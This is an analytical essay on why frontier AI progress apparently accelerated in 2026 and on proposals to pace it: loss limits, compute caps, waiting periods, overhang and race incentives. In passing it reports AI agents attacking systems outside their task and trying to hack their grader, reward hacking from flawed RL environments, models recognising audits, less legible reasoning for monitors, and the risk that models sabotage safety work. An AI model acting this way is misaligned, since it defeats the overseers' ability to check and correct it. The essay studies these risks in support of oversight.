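The most consequential explanation for the recent acceleration is that AI systems now do much of the work of improving AI. Cotra worked out how much faster researchers would have to be for this to double the pace of progress:

1. The growth of effective compute is the sum of the growth in training compute and the growth from better methods. If each normally provides half of the growth and compute grows no faster than before, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total. If methods normally provide two-thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.
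2. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple economic model, the rate of discovery is proportional to √(labour × experiment compute). If only labour increases, it has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. To keep up the new pace, the boost to labour has to keep growing, and Cotra guesses that it is now about tenfold.

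Anthropic's staff informally reported a boost of about 12 times, which is close to Cotra's figure. But the calculation magnifies any error in the overall speed-up it starts from. METR's range includes speed-ups of both 1.3 and 3. If half of the growth normally comes from methods, a speed-up of 1.3 requires 2.6 times the labour and a speed-up of 3 requires 25 times, before allowing for new ideas becoming harder to find.

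Kwa (2026), also at METR, used the amount of code merged at Anthropic to estimate how much coding agents increase researchers' output. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they had from 2021 to 2024. The gain in research must be smaller because coding is only part of research, but in every economic model Kwa tried, coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. This assumes that a line of code is as useful and concise as before. If agents write longer programs for the same job, the estimate is too high. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

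If AI is the cause, progress could lead to still faster progress. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a loop in which more capable models provide more research labour, the extra labour increases total research effort, and the extra effort produces more capable models. A common objection is that a shortage of computing power for experiments will stop extra labour from increasing total research effort. Davidson replies that the pace of progress has already doubled without faster growth in compute, which rules out the strongest form of the objection, though a shortage could still slow research later. This reply depends on the claim that extra labour caused the doubling. Davidson accepts that RL also made progress easier for a given amount of effort, and considers it uncertain whether the loop is strong enough to keep progress accelerating.

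Some of the researchers METR interviewed pointed to causes other than AI. According to dprkay, two of the eleven quoted in the report mentioned hiring, and one of them called it the biggest factor. Another favoured a non-AI explanation that Anthropic redacted.

### Other causes

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a more ordinary account of the break in OpenAI's loss. OpenAI had trouble scaling up pretraining for about two years, while its researchers went on finding improvements that no large model yet used. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described the model known as Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company could then apply the stored improvements together and use computing power that it had not been able to exploit, a case of overhang. Five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2, and outside estimates put the length of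 a very large training run at three to four months, so there was time for further scaling.

gw presents this as the explanation that others have to beat and criticises METR for leaving it out. It accounts well for the timing and for the flat years before the break. It also fits the milder change at Anthropic, whose loss had kept falling. But a backlog at OpenAI can't explain why Anthropic's models improved twice as fast on AECI.

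In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread that began in 2024 and continued after METR's assessment, the blogger nostalgebraist (2024) suggests that Anthropic's speedup was a delayed gain from RL. The frontier of ECI became about twice as steep in 2024, but only OpenAI's models sped up at that time. Anthropic's sped up similarly in late 2025, a change visible in the public scores. If AI assistance had doubled the pace on top of the gain from reasoning models, the frontier should now be moving four times as fast as before 2024. Instead, each laboratory has doubled its pace once. Nobody attributed OpenAI's doubling to coding agents, which were then too weak, so they may not be needed to explain Anthropic's either.

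This is a strong objection to treating AECI alone as evidence of self-accelerating research. METR saw internal data on RL and still attributed most of the speed-up to AI, but its reasons are redacted. The RL explanation also doesn't account for the 2026 fall in pretraining loss.

Some of the apparent acceleration may come from how it is measured. Toby Ord suspects this of OpenAI's curve, which is based on little test text. dprkay points out that the error bars on AECI are very wide. dprkay also notes that benchmark authors respond to new models and developers respond to new benchmarks, which may tend to produce straight lines whatever the true pace of improvement. If so, an index could also hide a real acceleration.

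Several of these causes could operate together, and they predict different things for the next year or so.

| Explanation | Fall in OpenAI's loss | Faster rise in AECI | What to expect next |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up research | Could explain it | Could explain it | The pace keeps rising as models improve, unless experiments run short of compute |
| Delayed pretraining improvements | Explains it well | Does not explain it | OpenAI's loss falls more slowly once the backlog is used up |
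| One-time gain from RL | Does not explain it | Explains the size of the change | The pace at Anthropic stays roughly constant |
| Measurement artefact | Possible, with so little test text | Possible, with such wide error bars | The breaks shrink or move when researchers use new texts and tasks |

### Measures inside the laboratory

A laboratory's research can speed up months before the resulting models appear on any of these graphs. Kaplan's stated concern is recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better AI systems) without human oversight. Since a limit based on loss would miss gains from RL, Kaplan proposes that developers also track how much of their own research AI does, how they oversee AI agents, and how they allocate computing power.

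The first would replace much of Cotra's guesswork with a direct measurement, but someone has to decide what counts as a share of research. Agents might write 95 percent of a laboratory's code while people still choose every experiment and interpret every result. AI's share of the research would then be nearly all of it if measured by lines of code, but almost none if measured by decisions. Kwa's reasoning from merged code has the same problem.

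To measure oversight, a laboratory could record what fraction of its agents' actions a person or an independent monitor reviews, and how many deliberately planted errors the reviewers catch. Ability scores don't measure this, and two laboratories whose models improve equally fast may differ greatly in how much of their agents' work anyone checks. Lorica likewise argues that AI's share of development work and progress in monitoring deserve at least as much attention as the usual performance measures.

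Figures on how much compute a company uses for each stage of training could show a change in its approach before any model finishes training. If a company moved half of its pretraining compute to reinforcement learning, its loss curve might flatten while its models' abilities rose faster. Companies already have these figures, and Anthropic showed METR its training compute for each stage. Outsiders would need similar access to verify a company's reports, and companies may be reluctant to publish figures that could help their competitors.

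## How a limit on the rate of capability growth would work

A developer could use measurements like these to slow its own progress, and a government could require it to. Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) described an early version of this idea, a "controlled ascent" in which a rapidly self-improving AI slows down to give its programmers time to work on its goals. Current proposals place the limit on the company instead, so they don't depend on the AI slowing itself down.

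Anton Leicht's *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) divides such limits into input limits, safety gates and speed limits. An input limit caps a resource, such as computing power. A safety gate stops development at a set level until the developer meets a condition. A speed limit restricts how large the next step may be or how soon it may come. Each can apply while a company trains a model or when people start to use it.

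| Limit | In training | In deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Input limit | A cap on the share of computing power that goes into improving models | A cap on the computing power a company may use to run AI agents for its own research |
| Safety gate | No training beyond a set loss until monitoring has improved | No release until the model passes safety tests |
| Speed limit | A maximum rise in effective compute from one model to the next | A waiting period before a new model may do AI research |

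An input limit becomes less effective as methods improve, because developers can then get more capability from the same computing power. A safety gate causes no delay if the developer already meets the condition, but is effectively a halt if nobody knows how to meet it. A speed limit applies regardless of how well the safety work is going.

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, suggests that the US government start with the simplest limits and work towards better ones that are harder to run. The simplest is a temporary halt to training, which the government could enforce by making companies spend all their computing power on serving customers. Training would later resume under limits on computing power or on the use of new models for AI research.

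Lifland and colleagues would ultimately prefer a limit on risk itself, with independent assessors estimating how much risk each company creates. Their example is a ceiling of 1 percent existential risk (roughly, the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster) per month, which would add up to about 11 percent over a year. A company could then choose a safer algorithm that is ten times less efficient, or move faster when it had strong evidence of safety. But risk estimates are subjective, and Lifland and colleagues concede that this makes the system more vulnerable to an incompetent or malicious government.

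### Tests during training

A safety gate fails if a model exceeds the set level between two tests, so developers need a rule for when to test. Anthropic's 2023 safety policy required testing after every fourfold rise in effective compute, including in the middle of a training run. It also required testing every three months, to catch improvements from fine-tuning and new tools.

The fourfold rule alone can leave a long gap at the end of a run. If a run uses computing power at a steady rate, it reaches a quarter of its final compute after a quarter of its time. The next fourfold rise takes the remaining three-quarters of the time, or three months of a four-month run.

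A developer can also take smaller steps between runs. Suppose it wants a model with 16 times the effective compute of its last one. It could train that model directly, or first train and test models with 2, 4 and 8 times the compute. The full sequence uses 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 30 units of effective compute instead of 16, nearly twice as much. Fourfold steps use only 20 units but allow larger unexpected jumps between tests. Testing checkpoints from one large run would use even less compute. However, a checkpoint from pretraining hasn't yet had the RL that brings out many abilities, so the developer would have to give a copy some of that training before the test.

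Tests at regular dates need a safety margin because ability keeps growing between them. If time horizons keep doubling about every 3.6 months, as METR estimates, they grow over t months by a factor of

2^(t/3.6),

which is about 1.8 for three months and 3.2 for six.

A company might want stronger safeguards in place before any model reaches a time horizon of 100 hours. If it tests every three months, its models could go from 56 hours at one test to 100 hours at the next, so it must act once a model reaches 56 hours. If the safeguards take another two months to build, it must act at 38 hours.

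| Time between tests | Time to build safeguards | Growth over both | Horizon at which to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | none | 1.2-fold | 82 hours |
| 3 months | none | 1.8-fold | 56 hours |
| 3 months | 2 months | 2.6-fold | 38 hours |
| 6 months | none | 3.2-fold | 31 hours |
| 6 months | 2 months | 4.7-fold | 21 hours |

These figures assume that the tests are accurate. But the top of METR's 95 percent interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was about 2.3 times the central estimate, so the uncertainty in one measurement can be larger than three months of growth. A company that allowed for an error of that size would have to act when the measured time horizon reached about 25 hours, even with tests every three months and safeguards ready.

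The margin also depends on the pace of growth staying the same. If the doubling time fell to 1.8 months, the horizon would grow 3.2-fold in three months, and the company would need to test twice as often to keep its old margin. A capability jump is harder to allow for, since it could use up the whole margin between two tests. The calculation is therefore most useful for abilities that are already improving steadily.

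### Limits on deployment

Staged access means giving a new model to a few organisations first and to the public later. A developer whose model is unusually good at finding software flaws might first give it to the maintainers of widely used programs, so they can fix the flaws before attackers can use the model to find them. This slows the spread of a capability but not its growth, because the developer's own staff can use the model throughout.

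According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's post, Anthropic's best internal model in November scored 186.3 on AECI, compared with 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2, its strongest public model. The gap of 6.9 points is nearly three months of progress at the recent pace of about 29 points a year. A limit that applied only at release would not have covered the internal model.

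To limit internal use directly, Lifland and colleagues suggest a waiting period. Companies would use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least some months earlier, perhaps nine. This should slow the loop in which better models speed up the development of still better ones. It also postpones the time when a model used for this research is capable enough to sabotage safety work or train its successor to serve its own aims. At the current rate at which time horizons double, nine-month-old models would have less than a fifth of the time horizon of the newest ones.

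A simple model gives a sense of how much the wait could slow progress. Assume that AI does all the research and that ability grows in proportion to the ability of the models doing it. If k is the growth rate without a wait and τ is the length of the wait, the new growth rate g satisfies

g = k × e^(−gτ).

If the doubling time is 3.6 months, a nine-month wait would lengthen it to about 7.9 months, and a two-week wait to only 3.9 months. The real effect would probably be smaller, because people and additional computing power also contribute to progress.

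Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a wait of days. That would do little to slow the loop, but it would give evaluators time to examine a model before it starts work on its successor. In either version, an auditor would have to decide what counts as AI research, since an agent that speeds up a company's general-purpose software may also speed up its training runs.

### A common limit on loss

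Pachocki proposed a safety gate in training that all the leading developers would share. It would work as follows:

1. Developers agree on a first limit, based on log-perplexity and other measurements.
2. They agree on a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.
3. No developer crosses the limit until the milestone has been reached.
4. They then set the next limit and the next milestone.

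One possible milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of having a person or another model read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Pachocki expects this monitoring to become less reliable as loss falls, and expects models to get better at recognising tests.

Pachocki also expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's test text, though he doesn't know what they will be. OpenAI's best internal model had reached 0.732 in November 2026. If loss keeps falling at the rate Cotra and Denain estimated for the months since February, OpenAI will reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in about four. At the rate before February, the same progress would have taken roughly one and a half to two and a half years. Developers who want a limit in place before loss reaches that range therefore have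 little time to agree on one.

Loss is useful for this purpose because it is a single number, it doesn't reach a ceiling as quickly as most benchmarks, and developers can measure it before RL begins. It might also provide warning of abilities nobody has thought to test. The threshold that Du and colleagues found gives this some support, although they could not have predicted from loss alone which abilities to expect.

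A common limit also has to use a unit that is comparable across developers. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's software splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. If two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 180 nats, but one splits it into 250 tokens and the other into 360, their losses per token are 0.72 and 0.50 nats. A limit that barred losses below 0.70 nats per token would stop only the second model.

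Boaz Barak and others quickly replied that OpenAI had not made a specific proposal and that adjusting for tokenizers isn't hard. Dividing by bytes would solve this part of the problem, but choosing the text is harder. Other companies can't test their models on OpenAI's codebase without seeing it, and a model trained on the test text will score too well. An independent body could keep a private collection of text and run every company's models on it, but it would need access to those models before release.

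### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and that developers need shared measures for pacing, but raises three objections to a limit based on loss. The first is that loss misses gains from RL. The figures for four OpenAI models show how much it misses.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
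| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. Similarly, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279 on Anthropic's own scale, but their scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress would continue under such a limit. Among reasoning models with public parameters, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 52 percent as fast at a fixed pretraining loss as the best scores did overall, with a 95 percent interval of 35 to 75 percent. The result was about the same whether Ivanov measured loss on code, web text or other pretraining data. If the 52 percent figure also held for the leading closed models, whose best score rises by about 14 points a year, that score could still rise by about 7 points a year at a fixed loss.

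Ivanov treats this as the largest slowdown one could expect, and is unsure whether the result carries over to closed models. The estimate comes from a period when companies were free to improve pretraining. Under a limit, they would move staff and computing power to RL and longer reasoning, so progress at a fixed loss would probably speed up. A loss limit could still be worthwhile if it removed a third of the growth in capabilities, but it probably wouldn't stop the rest.

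Kaplan's second objection is that a company can make its loss look worse at almost no cost. According to 机器之心, the possible methods include:

- changing how the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) falls towards the end of training;
- adding other training goals alongside next-token prediction, or replacing it with a different method of generating text;
- letting the format of the test text drift away from the format of the training text.

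None of these needs to weaken the finished model. Even a small mismatch in format could matter. If a model has a loss of 0.70 on 95 percent of the test text and 1.40 on the other 5 percent because of an unfamiliar format, its average loss is 0.735. The extra 0.035 equals almost three months of progress at OpenAI's recent rate.

If a limit is based on a model's loss, the reported loss can be too high even when the company isn't cheating. Customers pay for a model's usefulness and never see its loss, so the company has little reason to fix a measurement flaw that makes the loss look too high. Lowering a broad ability score is harder, because the company must either sell a worse product or deliberately underperform on the tests, which auditors are more likely to detect.

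Davidmanheim thinks loss is harder to game than most other plausible measures, but agrees that sabotaging it on a known set of text would be trivial. A developer who wants a model to look more capable will find loss difficult to fake, because the model has to predict unseen text better. Under a limit, developers instead have an incentive to make the model look less capable, which is easy. Independent auditors could reduce the problem by checking the training method and choosing the test text themselves.

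The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would lead developers to use more RL. They could train a smaller base model much more intensively on rewarded tasks, or even move some next-token prediction into the RL stage. Kaplan considers this more dangerous than better pretraining. Anthropic uses thousands of RL environments (sets of tasks with automatic rewards), and a mistake in one of them can teach a model to pursue a high score instead of doing the task. Flawed environments contributed to some of the company's recent incidents.

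Kaplan compares four Claude models that entered later training at about the same time as evidence that stronger pretraining helps. An automated audit scored them for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better. The scores fell as the base models got larger and stronger: 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

Kaplan calls this preliminary, and it is weak evidence for the size of the effect because it covers only four models from one company. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, so it may have behaved better because it recognised the audit. Pachocki expects this weakness in audits to get worse as loss falls. The comparison also doesn't test Kaplan's main claim. That would require models of equal overall ability, some with stronger pretraining and others with heavier RL.

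Stronger pretraining also has a safety drawback. OpenAI found that models with lower loss can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. The written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was also somewhat less legible than that of earlier models, and Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than its predecessors at controlling its written reasoning when asked. Kaplan replies that the models used as monitors will improve with pretraining too. Whether they will improve fast enough is an empirical question central to the disagreement. If they do, a limit on pretraining gives up a safer kind of progress, but otherwise it protects one of the few ways of seeing what a model is doing.

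Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and track AI's role in research, and would also add a broad ability index such as ECI and tests of whether a model can evade monitoring. Evaluators working inside the companies would test unreleased models. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to this arrangement.

The two proposals are more similar than they appear in the debate, since Pachocki's limits would also use "other measurements". In practice, they differ mainly in what triggers a stop. Loss can be measured early but leaves out much of what makes a model capable, while an ability index includes the gains from RL but can be measured only once the model exists. A developer could use both, with a provisional limit on loss that triggers extra tests and a firm limit on measured ability that stops further training or internal use. Kaplan has named the measures but not the levels at which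 a company should stop, so his alternative is not yet a working limit.

### Moving computing power away from research

Any limit on finished models leaves developers free to keep improving their methods. Lorica reports that this is another of Anthropic's concerns about a pretraining limit. For example, if methods become three times as efficient each year, a company that waits 18 months can get about five times as much effective compute from the same hardware. The first model after the wait could bring a larger jump than the one the limit prevented. For this reason, Zach Stein-Perlman argues in a comment on Davidmanheim's post that limits should apply to AI research as a whole, and he prefers caps on computing power.

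Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, set out such a cap for the AI Futures Project. It begins with regular public reports on how each company uses its computing power:

1. The company logs every job that runs on its chips, with the type of work, the user and the hours of chip time.
2. It converts the hours on different chips into a common unit and uses AI and human reviewers to classify each job. Anything that helps to make models more capable counts as capabilities work, even if it also helps safety.
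3. It publishes the totals, and an independent auditor verifies them.

The company then moves computing power from capabilities research to other uses. In Larsen and Dean's example, capabilities work falls to about 20 percent of the total.

| Use of computing power | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
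| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The small remainder is customer traffic that the company later uses for training. This traffic also counts towards the cap, because otherwise a company could move some of its data collection into its public products and report it as customer service.

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" by a year. They use the term for a period of very rapid progress in which AI systems improve AI systems. They don't think a year would be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the time to prepare a more durable policy. They say they are not very confident in any particular detail, so the estimate is better read as an order of magnitude.

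A rough calculation shows why the delay would be limited. Lowering the share of computing power used for capabilities work from 64 to 15 percent cuts that computing power by a factor of 4.3. In Cotra's square-root model, discovery would slow by a factor of about 2.1 if labour stayed the same. But AI agents do some of the labour, and the cap also restricts the computing power they run on. If agents did all the labour and their work fell in proportion to their computing power, discovery would slow by a factor of 4.3.

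The effect then fades as companies add chips. If a company's total computing power triples every year, 15 percent of the new total will equal 64 percent of the original after about 16 months. Better methods would let the company reach the same level of ability even sooner. The cap would have to fall over time to keep the same pace for longer.

Lifland and colleagues had earlier proposed minimum shares of computing power for permitted uses instead of a cap on capabilities work. For example, a company would use at least 70 percent of its computing power to serve customers and at least 25 percent for safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for everything else. It would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share, so any capabilities advantage gained there would be shared with competitors. Auditors would therefore not need to judge whether each project in that share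 was really about safety. Publishing a discovery that improves capabilities could still speed up the field, however. Government evaluators would track models' abilities and adjust the minimum shares if progress was too fast.

Audited reports would be useful even without a cap. Larsen and Dean point out that a company can evade almost any rule about training by following it on some of its chips and hiding work on the others. A full account of chip hours makes that harder and lets competitors check whether a company that says it has slowed down really has. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* is a voluntary step in this direction. The company publishes figures on how it allocates computing power, though this doesn't commit it to changing the allocation. It also plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations, with access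 comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.

### Why compute thresholds are losing their value

Existing laws use training compute, a narrower measure than a company's total research effort. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP to identify frontier models, whose developers then have safety obligations. The threshold is easy to state, and developers can calculate a model's training compute before training starts, but its usefulness depends on a stable relationship between compute and capability.

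That relationship has weakened. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less. The disclosure covers only one company, but it shows that a model can be among the most capable in the world and still fall below the threshold.

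A compute threshold for a single training run may not limit capability growth, mainly because methods improve. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year, a model that needed 10^26 FLOP in 2023 would need only about 4 × 10^24 in 2026. Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier in future without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in one training run, even with no restriction on its research. The developer would still need a lot of computing power for experiments, synthetic data and RL, but a threshold for one run doesn't include the thousands of experiments that made the run efficient.

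Since June 2026, Anthropic has called for lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25 FLOP. At the same assumed rate of improvement, a tenfold reduction would offset only about two years of progress in methods. The lower threshold would also cover some older or less efficient models that are much weaker than those lawmakers have in mind. Regulators could instead count effective compute, but they would need details of each company's methods to calculate it. In Don't Worry About the Vase, a METR employee doubts that loss is exactly the right measure for pacing but considers it much better than compute alone, because it reflects gains in efficiency.

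## Arguments and models of what slowing down gains and costs

Even a limit that works as intended is worthwhile only if it lowers risk by more than it costs. The case for limiting the pace of capability growth runs as follows:

1. Some future models could cause a catastrophe if developers build them before they have adequate safeguards.
2. Safeguards take calendar time to develop and test.
3. Without a limit, capabilities can grow faster than safeguards improve.
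4. A limit gives safety work more time, and smaller steps make each new model easier to test against the last.
5. Developers should therefore limit the pace.

The conclusion also holds only if developers use enough of the extra time for safety and less careful rivals don't overtake them in the meantime.

### Amodei's case for pacing

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for slowing down now. One is that AI progress had sped up drastically since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The other is an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a large group of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. The damage was minimal, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, equally misaligned but more capable agents could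 take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Because this timeline is not a calculated forecast, the incident is better evidence that safeguards are inadequate than of when that will become catastrophic.

Amodei proposes three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so they can check its safety practices, its training methods and its models. Anthropic has committed to this on its own.
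2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some forms of agreement would need government support for legal reasons.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic's own commitment doesn't slow anything down. The slowing would begin with the agreements between companies.

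Amodei still thinks the pause some people called for in 2023 made little sense. The models of that time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so using them to study the alignment of powerful AI would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models misbehave in informative ways, and Amodei believes an extra year or two of alignment research on them could greatly reduce the risk. The argument is a good reason to expect more from a year of research now than in 2023, but it applies less to work that doesn't depend on advanced models, such as drafting laws or working out how to audit data centres. It could also justify waiting again, since next year's models will be even more informative.

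In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in the lead has much to gain from rules that keep every company in its current position. This incentive doesn't make Amodei's argument wrong, but it supports Karpf's main concern about whether the industry should regulate itself at all.

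### Whether the extra time makes AI safer

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) says that safe development depends on progress in safety, the ability to evaluate risk, and the ability to hold capabilities back, which is necessary when the first two fall behind. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

Delay has a downside even if every developer complies and there are no side effects, because people go on dying of causes that advanced AI might have prevented. Carlsmith puts an individual's background risk of dying at about 0.75 percent a year. For civilisation, the assumed risk of a catastrophe unrelated to AI is about 0.1 percent a year. Even if safe superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would remove both risks, another year of delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and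 1 percentage point.

If the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent and a year of safety work removes a tenth of it, the risk falls by 2 percentage points, which comfortably outweighs the loss from waiting. If the risk is only 0.5 percent, removing a tenth lowers it by 0.05 points, too little to justify the delay on either measure. Carlsmith therefore expects the first few years of delay to be worthwhile but is less sure about decades, and criticises advocates who would hold AI back until someone can prove it safe.

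All of this depends on what developers do with the time. A company that stops training for six months can assign its researchers to safety or to finding better training methods. Only the first lowers the risk, and outsiders would need audited reports like those Larsen and Dean propose to know which the company chose.

Carlsmith argues that slowing down can help even if AI systems will soon do most of the safety research. It delays the better systems, but those systems will also need time to do the research. Suppose a safety team completes one unit of work a month with today's models and will complete three a month with the next generation. A limit that doubles the time developers spend at each level of capability would double the safety work done at each level. The timing of the extra months also matters, since four of them would yield 4 units with today's models and 12 with the next generation.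 A limit meant to support this kind of research must also leave safety teams enough computing power and access to the best models.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares would first use the time gained by slowing down to make people smarter, because they doubt that people at current levels of intelligence can solve the alignment problem. Carlsmith expects most versions of that plan to take more than a decade, and doubts that governments could maintain an international limit for that long.

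### Step size and overhang

Slower growth gives developers more time between models, but it makes the capability jumps smaller only if developers also increase effective compute by less with each model. If a developer's next model has ten times the effective compute of its last, the difference between the two is about the same whether they are one or two years apart. Even small compute increases don't guarantee small jumps. GPT-3's arithmetic scores rose clearly above chance within a 1.9-fold increase in compute, so a developer increasing compute 1.5-fold with each model would have only one or two models within such a rise.

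A halt can even make the next step larger, because of overhang. AI Impacts, in *Cruxes for overhang*, uses the term for how much leading laboratories could quickly increase their systems' capabilities if they wanted to and the rules allowed it, which one can measure in orders of magnitude of training compute. Suppose the effective compute available for a training run grows tenfold a year. Over m months it grows by a factor of

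10^(m/12).

A company that trains a new model every two months takes steps of about 1.5-fold. If it halts training for six months while its chips and methods keep improving, its next step can be 3.2-fold, equal to three ordinary steps with no models in between to test. After a year's halt, the step can be tenfold.

A slow pace can build up overhang too. If a limit lets companies increase the effective compute they use threefold a year while the amount available to them grows tenfold, after a year they could increase their use by another factor of 3.3 as soon as the limit ended.

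The size of the overhang depends on what the limit covers. Epoch AI, in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, puts the growth of training compute at about fivefold a year, so better methods would have to contribute another factor of two for total growth to be tenfold. If a six-month halt also stopped companies from adding chips, better methods alone would allow a 1.4-fold step afterwards. If it stopped research on methods but let companies keep buying chips, the step could be 2.2-fold. If it stopped both, there would be no overhang.

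Regulators could also control how training resumes. If companies could take steps of at most 1.5-fold after the six-month halt, at least a month apart, they would use up the overhang in five steps over four months. If the steps had to be at least two months apart, companies would never catch up, because each step would use only the growth since the last one. A limit on step size with no minimum interval would be much weaker, since a company could take several steps within days and leave no time for careful tests.

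Overhang can also make a halt less helpful without making it harmful, a distinction that *Against “argument from overhang risk”* draws. If companies fully catch up after a six-month halt, the halt delays the models they would have built during it but not the later ones. Safety researchers still get six more months with the existing models. The halt does net harm only if the larger jump in capability afterward adds more risk than the researchers' work removed.

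### Overhang in other technologies

AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* reports on a search through several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases in which something outside the technology interrupted a steady trend and better inputs then led to rapid growth. The graphs came from 21 case studies and a database with 135 entries.

Only the land speed record came close. Nobody broke it between 1939 and 1947, and significant progress didn't resume until 1963. The Second World War had diverted industry to other work, but engineers kept improving engines, and in 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record for the first time. Speeds then rose very quickly for two years but didn't quite reach the old trend before progress stopped again.

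Other cases fit the overhang pattern less well. The bandwidth of fibre-optic cables stopped growing for a time and then caught up with its trend, but the pause came from a technical problem, because the next design needed three changes at once. Americans drank less alcohol after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest a sudden fall in costs, though no good cost data exist. In a follow-up discussion of *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, the navies of the great powers between the world wars also fit poorly. Only the US navy's growth looked somewhat like overhang, and that probably had more to do with politics than technology.

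AI Impacts suggests that catch-up growth is rare because governments seldom lift restrictions completely, investors and skilled workers move to other fields, and suppliers have less reason to improve an input when a major customer stops buying it. These reasons apply best to long bans. A six-month halt in training wouldn't drive many researchers out of AI, and companies would still want chips to serve their customers.

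AI may also differ from the other technologies. A reader of AI Impacts argues that the bottleneck for many technologies is research on the technology itself, whereas for AI it may be computing power, which will keep getting cheaper during a halt. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) describes AI moving from unused computing power to a shortage. A shortage means few idle chips, but a halt in training would free many chips for serving customers, and companies could move them back to training afterwards. The essay also notes that the World Wide Web grew rapidly without any earlier ban, because computers and modems were already in homes and offices. The backlog of pretraining improvements that gw suspects at OpenAI would be a similar case and more relevant than racing cars. The historical search is therefore a good reason not to assume that progress always catches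 up after a long ban, but it is weak evidence that a short halt in AI training would create no overhang.

### Rivals and the incentive to race

A company can slow down alone if it is ahead, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead". This requires no agreement or enforcement, but a company that is three months ahead gains only three months. To gain more, several companies or countries have to slow down together.

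People often compare an AI race to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. Carlsmith argues that such a race may be easier to stop. In one of the essay's examples, a country faces a 50 percent risk of human extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if its rival does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. We can add illustrative values for that country: 100 if it survives and leads, 40 if it survives under its rival's lead, 70 if neither dominates, and 0 for extinction. We also assume that if both rush, each is equally likely to finish first.

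| First country's choice | Rival waits | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 63 | 16 |
| Rush | 50 | 33 |

The country does best by matching its rival, whether the rival rushes or waits. This is a stag hunt, a game named after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. Each side will cooperate if it expects the other to, so a country that is confident its rival will cheat can cause the race it expects by rushing first.

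The result depends on the values assigned to the outcomes. If the country valued a world in which neither side dominates at 50 instead of 70, waiting together would be worth 45 and it would rush even if its rival waited. Carlsmith also warns that leaders may misjudge the risks, and a government that thinks the chance of extinction is near zero has little reason to wait.

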